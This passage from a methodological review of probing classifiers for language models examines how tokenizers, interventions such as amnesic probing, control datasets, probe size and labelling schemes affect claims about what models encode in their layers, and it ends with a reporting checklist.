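|---|---|---|---|---|---|
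| BERT | 56.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 79.5 | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 60% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 83.9 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 80.8 | 55.8 | 82.7 | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 85.4 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 56.3 | 85.1 | 20% |

Slashes raised every model's best score by 2 to 13 points. ByT5 base, which always splits words into bytes, reached 81.0%. Liao and Shi conclude that subwords are too coarse to represent rhymes well.

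The embedding-layer scores cast some doubt on this. At that layer, the last token's vector contains nothing about the first word, so a probe can't use it to determine whether the two words rhyme. Yet the probe was right 72.5% of the time on Llama 3.1, so something about the second word alone must predict the answer in this dataset. With slashes, the last token is a single letter, and the score for the Llama models drops to 56.3%. It stays near 70% for BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which add a position vector at this layer. The last letter's position reveals the combined length of the two words, so length also seems to help predict the answer. Slashes may have helped partly by making word length easier to detect.

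The study's controls can't detect this problem. Liao and Shi trained probes on random vectors and, for two of the models, on random labels, and both kinds scored at chance, as they should. But random vectors contain no information about word length, and random labels are unrelated to it. A probe trained only on the second word and the length of the pair would be a better baseline.

The depth at which the probe scores best is more informative. Splitting words into letters with slashes changed the scores, but the best one came at the same depth in all six models, at least when depth is measured in steps of a fifth of the model. On ByT5 base, the probe started at chance and reached 79.6% a fifth of the way through. So splitting a word into many tokens seems to delay this information by a few layers at most.

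A second experiment concerns syllables. Liao and Shi define a distance between the places where a tokenizer splits a word and the places where its syllables meet. For a word with $n+1$ letters, $b_i$ is 1 if the tokenizer splits the word after letter $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ does the same for syllables:

$$\text{STAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |b_i - c_i|$$

"Sandhamn" has two syllables, Sand and hamn, but three tokens, Sand, ham and n. The two divisions differ at one of the seven places where the word can be split, so the distance between them is 1/7, or about 0.14.

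Linear probes then predicted the number of syllables in each word. Their score ($R^2$) would be 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for always predicting the average. A fifth of the way through Llama 3.1, the score was 0.936 for words with a distance of 0 and 0.783 for words with a distance above 0.25. Liao and Shi take this as evidence that tokens that match syllables help a model represent the structure of spoken words.

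A simpler explanation is that when the distance is 0, each syllable is exactly one token, so a probe can find the number of syllables by counting tokens. The embedding-layer scores support this. On matching words, the probe scored 0.999 on BERT and 0.945 on GPT-Neo, whose position vectors give the token count before any layer has run. It scored only 0.188 on Llama 3.1, which has no position vectors. GPT-2, at 0.027, is an unexplained exception. The gap between the two groups of words is therefore mostly an effect on measurement.

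The same words also gave better predictions of pronunciation, for which counting tokens helps less. The gap was smaller, 0.387 against 0.349 at the best depth of Llama 3.1.

### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizer

All these comparisons involve models that differ in more than their vocabulary, or inputs that were rare in a model's training data. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models with the same design, data sources and number of training steps, each using the tokenizer of a well-known model. A token that occurs in several vocabularies started with the same random vector in each of those models. The vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5's tokenizer to over 256,000.

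They measured task performance and did not train any probes. Their test has about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, with variations such as typos, missing accents and unusual formatting. The score is the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

The average drop was 0.17 with the TokenMonster tokenizer, 0.22 with four others, including ByT5's, and 0.24 to 0.27 with the rest. Vocabulary size doesn't explain this order. TokenMonster has only 32,000 entries, all built from English text, and ByT5's vocabulary of 259 entries did as well as XGLM's very large one. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did best because it splits a word the same way regardless of capitals and spaces. But it was also less accurate on the unaltered questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

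Some effects come from how a tokenizer cleans up its input rather than from its vocabulary. On text with decorative Unicode letters, the drop was only 0.11 with XGLM's tokenizer and over 0.5 with all the others, because XGLM's first converts such letters to ordinary ones. The fourteen tokenizers differ not only in their cleanup rules but also in their vocabularies, the methods used to build them and the text they were built from.

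Even these models differ in more than vocabulary. They trained on equal numbers of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the model with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's. To check whether this difference mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text. They found that the amount affected accuracy on the normal questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness. The models also vary in total size, since each has about a billion weights outside its embedding tables and the largest vocabularies add about a billion more.

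These models are a better starting point for probing than mT5 and ByT5. They are public and have the same number of layers and the same width, so a researcher could compare their full layer profiles without adjusting for relative depth.

### A tokenizer swap in French

In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) report that changing only the tokenizer can make a benchmark score drop sharply. They trained a small GPT-2 on 92 million words of French. A second version, trained with more instructions and encyclopedia text and a different tokenizer, scored 7.7 points lower on a set of GLUE tasks. To find the cause, they trained more models, each with a single change.

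| Model | GLUE tasks | French grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0 | 83.5 |
| All changes | 43.3 | 82.7 |
| Original recipe, trained again | 46.1 | 83.1 |
| Only more instructions | 50.7 | 83.3 |
| Only more encyclopedia text | 50.7 | 83.1 |
| Only the new tokenizer | 43.5 | 82.7 |

The model with only the new tokenizer scored almost as low as the one with all the changes. But it scored only 2.6 points below the retrained original, which is the proper comparison because it used the same text. Retraining the original recipe with the sentences in a different order had already lowered the score by 4.9 points, so it is plausible but unproven that the tokenizer caused the collapse. The new tokenizer also differs from the old one in two ways, since it has 16,000 entries instead of 50,000 and was built from child-directed speech.

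Wasserman and Beauchemin have a good explanation for why such scores are fragile. The model doesn't learn the GLUE tasks here, and its answer is whichever of a few single tokens it assigns the highest probability, so the result depends on how common those tokens are in its vocabulary. The grammar test compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, and its scores hardly changed. A probe avoids this particular problem because it learns from examples which vectors go with which label.

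### Vocabulary size on its own

None of these experiments varies only the size of the vocabulary and probes every layer. Xue and colleagues came closest, with a model whose vocabulary was 47,198 single characters. Nearly every English character is one byte, so this model and ByT5 split English text almost identically despite their very different vocabulary sizes. The character model scored 11.2 on summarizing English news articles, and ByT5 scored 11.5. Adding vocabulary entries without making tokens longer therefore seems to do little, but these scores again measure performance after fine-tuning.

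Byte-pair encoding makes a better experiment possible. Because it adds entries one at a time, the first 8,000 entries of a 32,000-entry vocabulary are a complete vocabulary, built from the same text by the same rules. A researcher could train models with the first 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 entries, using identical layers and several seeds, and probe each layer. Comparing the models on words that all three vocabularies keep whole would test whether a larger vocabulary changes the representation of words that it doesn't split differently. Comparing them on words that the smallest vocabulary splits but a larger one keeps whole would show how many layers the model with the smallest vocabulary needs to match the other models' probing results.

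### Amount, layer or measurement

Only the partial-token models clearly receive less information, because their inputs lack some of the letters. Ordinary tokenizers rarely discard anything except capitals, accents or unknown characters. Models with different ordinary tokenizers therefore receive nearly the same information about a sentence, divided up differently. A gap between their probing scores is more likely to reflect how easily a probe can extract information from the vectors than how much information the models received.

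There is good evidence that the vocabulary affects the lowest layers, where a model with short tokens has little information about whole words. There is no good evidence that it changes where a property peaks in the higher layers. The slashes did not move the peak, and comparing mT5 with ByT5 can't show whether the vocabulary does, because their encoders have different depths.

Many of the largest gaps come from measurement, including the syllable scores for words that match their tokens and probably the Hindi result. If two subword models differ at the embedding layer, the vocabulary is a likely cause. If they differ at their best layers, a researcher should first check whether token counts and word lengths can predict the labels.

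## What a probing result does and does not show

If a gap between two models remains after every check on tokens, probes and seeds, it shows that a classifier can read a property more easily from one model's vectors than from the other's. Papers often also claim that one model knows more grammar, or that it processes grammar at a certain depth, but those claims need other evidence.

Belinkov sorts the criticisms of probing into five groups. Two concern what to compare a score with and which classifier to use, and researchers developed control tasks and codelength in response. The other three limit what even a well-measured score can mean. The model may not use the information the probe finds, a dataset may represent a task poorly, and researchers have to choose in advance which property to probe for. By Belinkov's account, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) had already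 pointed out that probing only reveals correlations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes the disagreement about whether a probe should be simple or powerful.

### Correcting a model with a probe

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this in *Under the Hood* with a recurrent language model and subject-verb agreement. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model has to track that "estimate" is singular. They tested 41 such sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by substituting other words of the same grammatical type. The model gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

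Probes trained to predict the verb's number from the model's top-layer internal states were right about 90% of the time in sentences where the model chose the correct verb, and about 62% of the time where it chose the wrong one. The difference was already there at the subject, several words before the verb.

They then stopped the model just after the subject and applied the probe. They used the gradient of the probe's error to change the states slightly, so that the probe's prediction moved toward the correct number, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose to 85.4% on the original sentences and 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In the example above, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but after the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one.

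The first gain is only three sentences out of 41, but the second is about 18 out of 369. Because the method uses the correct answer, it can't show that the model would have reached that answer without being given it. It does show that the model responds to the pattern the probe found, because the change should have had little effect if the probe had relied on something the model doesn't use.

### Removing a property from BERT

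Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach and removed information. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse without it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on. If the probe's weights are $W$, this means multiplying each vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $WPh = 0$. For example, if the probe uses only the first number of the vector (3, 4), the result is (0, 4).
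3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common label, to within a point.
4. Pass the final vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing anything from a vector can make the model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A property counts as used only if removing it harms the predictions more than removing the random directions does.

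The table shows results for the last layer. With nothing removed, BERT predicts a word correctly about 94% of the time when it can see the word and about 57% of the time when the word is masked. The probe scores are for visible words.

| Property | Probe | Most common label | Visible, random directions removed | Visible, property removed | Masked, random directions removed | Masked, property removed |
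|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

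A probe can read both the start of a phrase and a word's part of speech from BERT's last layer, but of the two, only part of speech affects BERT's predictions of visible words. The probe finds phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information doesn't hurt the predictions. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowers prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does.

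Elazar and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that grammatical relations also matter for word prediction. Removing the relations took out 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. With masked words, the procedure destroyed everything in the vectors, and the scores for the two removals were identical. Under Elazar and colleagues' own rule, identical scores are no evidence that the model uses the relations.

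They also report that a property's probing accuracy is unrelated to the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.09). With only six properties, a moderate correlation could easily be missed. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model may not use a property that a probe can read.

The effect of removing part-of-speech information also depends on the kind of word, which an average over all words does not show. When words were masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final".

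### Where BERT uses part of speech

Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal at earlier layers and ran the changed vectors through BERT's remaining layers. When words were masked, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read part of speech accurately only toward the last layers. When words were visible, a probe could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11. The layer where a probe scores best is therefore not always where the model relies most on the property.

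This may also explain why phrase boundaries seemed useless at the last layer. When words were masked, removing phrase-boundary information had its largest effect in the middle layers (5 to 7), so BERT may have finished using it by the last layer.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers must have rebuilt that information from what the linear probes had missed. So if removal at an early layer has a small effect, the removal may have been incomplete.

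### When equal scores hide different uses

Belinkov contrasts the two studies. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that probes can identify features a model uses, while Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probing accuracy doesn't imply use. Both can be right, because the first study concerns grammatical number in a recurrent network and the second concerns six properties of BERT, some of which BERT does use. Determining whether a particular model uses a particular property requires an intervention on that property in that model.

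Two models with the same probing score may still work differently. For example, a part-of-speech probe might score 96% on both A and B, but removing part of speech might lower A's word-prediction accuracy by 22 points more than removing random directions does, and B's by only 2 points more. Either model would suit someone building a tagger on frozen vectors, since the probing score measures what a tagger needs, but someone explaining how the models choose their next word can't treat them as alike. Despite the small drop, B may still use part of speech at an earlier layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

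Comparing these effects between models takes care. Removing 264 directions removes a third of the dimensions of BERT's vector but only 6% of a 4,096-dimensional one, so each model needs its own random control. Predicting a masked word is also a different task from predicting the next word, so a ten-point loss may not mean the same thing in both.

Some evidence suggests that differences in use are common. Agarwal and colleagues found that probing scores did not predict results on tests of grammar, whether for BLiMP as a whole, for individual phenomena or for selected sets of difficult sentence pairs. Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. When tested on their output, models do clearly better on some areas of grammar than on others, but probing studies report success about equally often in all of them.

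How easily a property can be extracted may predict its use in some settings. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models relied more on properties with a shorter codelength, meaning those that were easier to extract. When a model makes an error, the information it needed may still be present in its states. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports that a recurrent network that had to recover the suffixes of Basque words largely encoded the necessary information even when it chose the wrong suffix. In the English model of Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, wrong verbs coincided with corrupted information about number.

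Despite all this, only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions.

### Properties that training doesn't reward

A model may also encode a property that is useless for the task it was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with control datasets, in which every training example has the same value of the property. From the inference dataset MultiNLI, they selected 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense can't help a model decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, because it never varies. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and another with only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

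They trained four simple sentence encoders on each control dataset and on random samples of MNLI of the same size. Then they froze the encoders and trained a small network as the probe. The probe's training and test data used different words for the verb or noun in question, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing those words. The table shows the results for a recurrent encoder that averages its word vectors. Guessing gives 50%.

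| Property | Word vectors at the start | Random sample | Control dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

When the encoders started from pretrained GloVe word vectors, those trained on the random samples scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only by 0.8 points on average. Most of the information evidently came from the GloVe vectors. Starting from random vectors lowered the tense score by about 20 points, but the probe still did better than chance. An untrained encoder would be a useful further baseline.

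The result depends on the hard-to-check assumption that attending to tense helps a model on ordinary MNLI. Ravichander and colleagues warn that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task, so inference in general may require tense even if MNLI hardly does. The labelled data used to train a probe has the same limitation, and the best remedy is to test a property on several datasets.

To remove such doubts, they also built an artificial task in which the model receives two strings of letters and decides whether both start with the same letter. For example, "b" and "ba" match, but "b" and "ab" don't. They inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect from the model's vectors whether a string contained a "c", with accuracy considerably above chance.

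With vectors of 10 numbers instead of 600, the model solved the task as well as before, but the probe found less about the "c". This is perhaps the most important result for comparing language models. If it carries over to them, a model with wide vectors could score higher on some property just because it has room for information it doesn't need. But the evidence comes from a small recurrent network and strings of three letters, so it is only a reason to check the effect of width.

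How far the general criticism applies to pretrained language models is debatable. Knowing almost any property of text helps at least a little in predicting words, and a control dataset for tense, for example, would need billions of words without a single present-tense verb. Ravichander and colleagues also accept that probing remains informative for anyone who wants to reuse the vectors, however the information got there.

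### Two readings of a low score

A low score can mean that the vectors lack the information or that the probe couldn't extract it. Early studies often assumed that the vectors lacked it. Suppose a vector encodes grammatical number in the signs of two of its values, with equal signs for singular and opposite signs for plural. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, while a network with two hidden units can classify all four.

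*Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore treats choosing a probe as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, since we cannot learn anything about the vectors when an inaccurate probe fails. In practice, this means trying probes of several sizes. The scores below are invented.

| Probe | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Network, 50 hidden units | 95 | 90 | 81 |
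| Network, 500 hidden units | 96 | 95 | 81 |

With only a linear probe, B and C look equally poor. The larger probes' results suggest that B's vectors contain the property in a form harder to read, if a control rules out memorization. C's vectors more likely lack the property, though more training examples or another layer could still change that conclusion. Belinkov recommends comparing scores with an upper bound, such as the score of a model trained for the task on the text itself. If that model also scores 81%, the labels may be too noisy for any model to score higher.

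This matters most when the models differ in shape. Two versions of BERT base trained with different seeds have vectors of the same width, and a probe that suits one should suit the other reasonably well. BERT and an eight-billion-parameter Llama differ in vector width, number of layers, scale of the values and number of tokens per word. Any of these differences can make a probe fail on one model and succeed on the other, even when both contain the information.

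Sometimes the information really is absent. In a next-token model, the vector for "book" cannot contain information that only a later word reveals. The later word's vector may contain it, so probing that vector too helps distinguish the two readings.

Interventions have the same problem. Elazar and colleagues write that a model can't use information that a probe can't predict better than chance. Their own results at earlier layers contradict this, since BERT recovered part of speech after linear probes could no longer find it. Asking the model directly has a similar weakness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes that models are sensitive to the wording of a question, so their answers give only a lower bound on what they encode.

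### How the choice of labels moves the layers

A probe can only find what somebody has labelled, and there is usually more than one way to label it. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes for labelling semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver and Mary the recipient. PropBank uses numbered roles that stay fairly consistent across verbs. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, and groups verbs into classes. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase.

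They probed multilingual BERT on text labelled in all three schemes, so the sentences were the same for each scheme. The probe received the vectors of the verb and the other word, each with its own learned mix of layers. The centres in the table are the average layer numbers, weighted by those mixes.

| | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels, English | 5 | 23 | 189 |
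| Accuracy, English | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Accuracy on an untrained model, English | 67% | 47% | 18% |
| Centre for the verb, English | 5.47 | 4.28 | 4.36 |
| Centre for the other word, English | 6.11 | 6.05 | 6.16 |
| Number of labels, German | 10 | 29 | 300 |
| Centre for the verb, German | 5.18 | 5.24 | 5.13 |

In English, the centre for the verb is more than a layer later with PropBank than with the other schemes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the schemes assign roles. VerbNet and FrameNet do so by groups of verbs with related meanings, so the probe relies on the lower layers, where it can best identify the verb. PropBank is closer to syntax, and its probe used much the same layers as a probe for grammatical relations.

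The German results support this explanation. German PropBank's labels were converted from FrameNet data and are consistent only within a type of situation. With these labels, the gap disappears. The number of labels can't be the whole reason for the English gap, because German PropBank also has far fewer labels than German FrameNet.

Mixing weights can mislead when layers have vectors of different lengths, as Fayyaz and colleagues showed with XLNet. Here the model is the same for all three schemes, so the distortion should largely cancel out when the schemes are compared. It wouldn't cancel out in a comparison between a study that probed BERT with PropBank and one that probed XLNet with FrameNet.

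The labelling scheme also affects how much pretraining seems to contribute. On the same sentences, the trained model scores 29 points higher than the untrained one with PropBank labels and 74 points higher with FrameNet labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend naming the labelling scheme and its exact version, and testing more than one scheme and language where possible.

Dropping fixed labels altogether is harder. Belinkov mentions one attempt, in which Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) let a probe form its own groups. The groups reflected known distinctions, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and some that common datasets don't label.

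### English and BERT

The available labels also determine which languages researchers study. Of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 91% tested English and 69% tested only English. When models are tested on their output, accuracy falls by about seven points with each step down a five-level scale of how many resources a language has. It is risky to assume that layer profiles from English hold for languages at the bottom of that scale.

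The concentration on BERT began early. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model. The concentration persists in descriptions of the field. Palikhe and colleagues list probing with classifiers among the methods for models with an encoder, such as BERT and T5, but not for decoder-only models. Researchers do probe decoder-only models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so this emphasis reflects habit more than any technical obstacle.

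### Rewriting a common claim

Most studies broadly report that language models encode syntax in their middle layers, but their evidence is narrower than that summary. It comes mostly from BERT and English, and Vigneaux and colleagues found the best layer for syntactic trees less than a third of the way through GPT-J. "Syntax" can mean part of speech, grammatical relations or whole trees, under any of several labelling schemes. Probes don't test whether the model uses this information. Most studies also find syntax in the other layers, though more weakly.

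The measurements by Fayyaz and colleagues support a narrower version:

The released BERT base was pretrained on English books and Wikipedia with a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A small classifier that predicts the grammatical relation between two words from this model's representations reaches its highest compression, 15.25, at layer 8 of 12, compared with 10.75 at layer 3 and 11.06 at layer 12.

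An abstract can shorten this to "in BERT base, grammatical relations are easiest to read at layer 8". Because the same study covered XLNet and ELECTRA, the abstract can also make the somewhat broader claim that compression for grammatical relations peaked between layers 6 and 8 in three 12-layer English models from 2018 to 2020. To claim that BERT relies on these relations at layer 8, a researcher would have to remove them there and show that this does more damage than a random control.

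### What a report must state

Belinkov doesn't expect every study to run every control, and few could afford to. But readers can only judge a comparison if the paper states the following:

- the exact version of each model, its pretraining objective and text, any later fine-tuning, and the number of seeds
- the tokenizer, the vocabulary size, the average number of tokens per word, and how the researcher combined the vectors of split words
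- whether the probed words were visible or masked
- the labelled dataset, its language and size, the labelling scheme and the number of labels
- the type and size of the probe, and the settings tried for each model
- the score at every layer, with its uncertainty, next to the scores for an untrained model and for always choosing the most common label
- whether the claim concerns a trained model, a training recipe or a single factor
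- for any claim about use, the intervention, the layer at which it took place and the result of the random control
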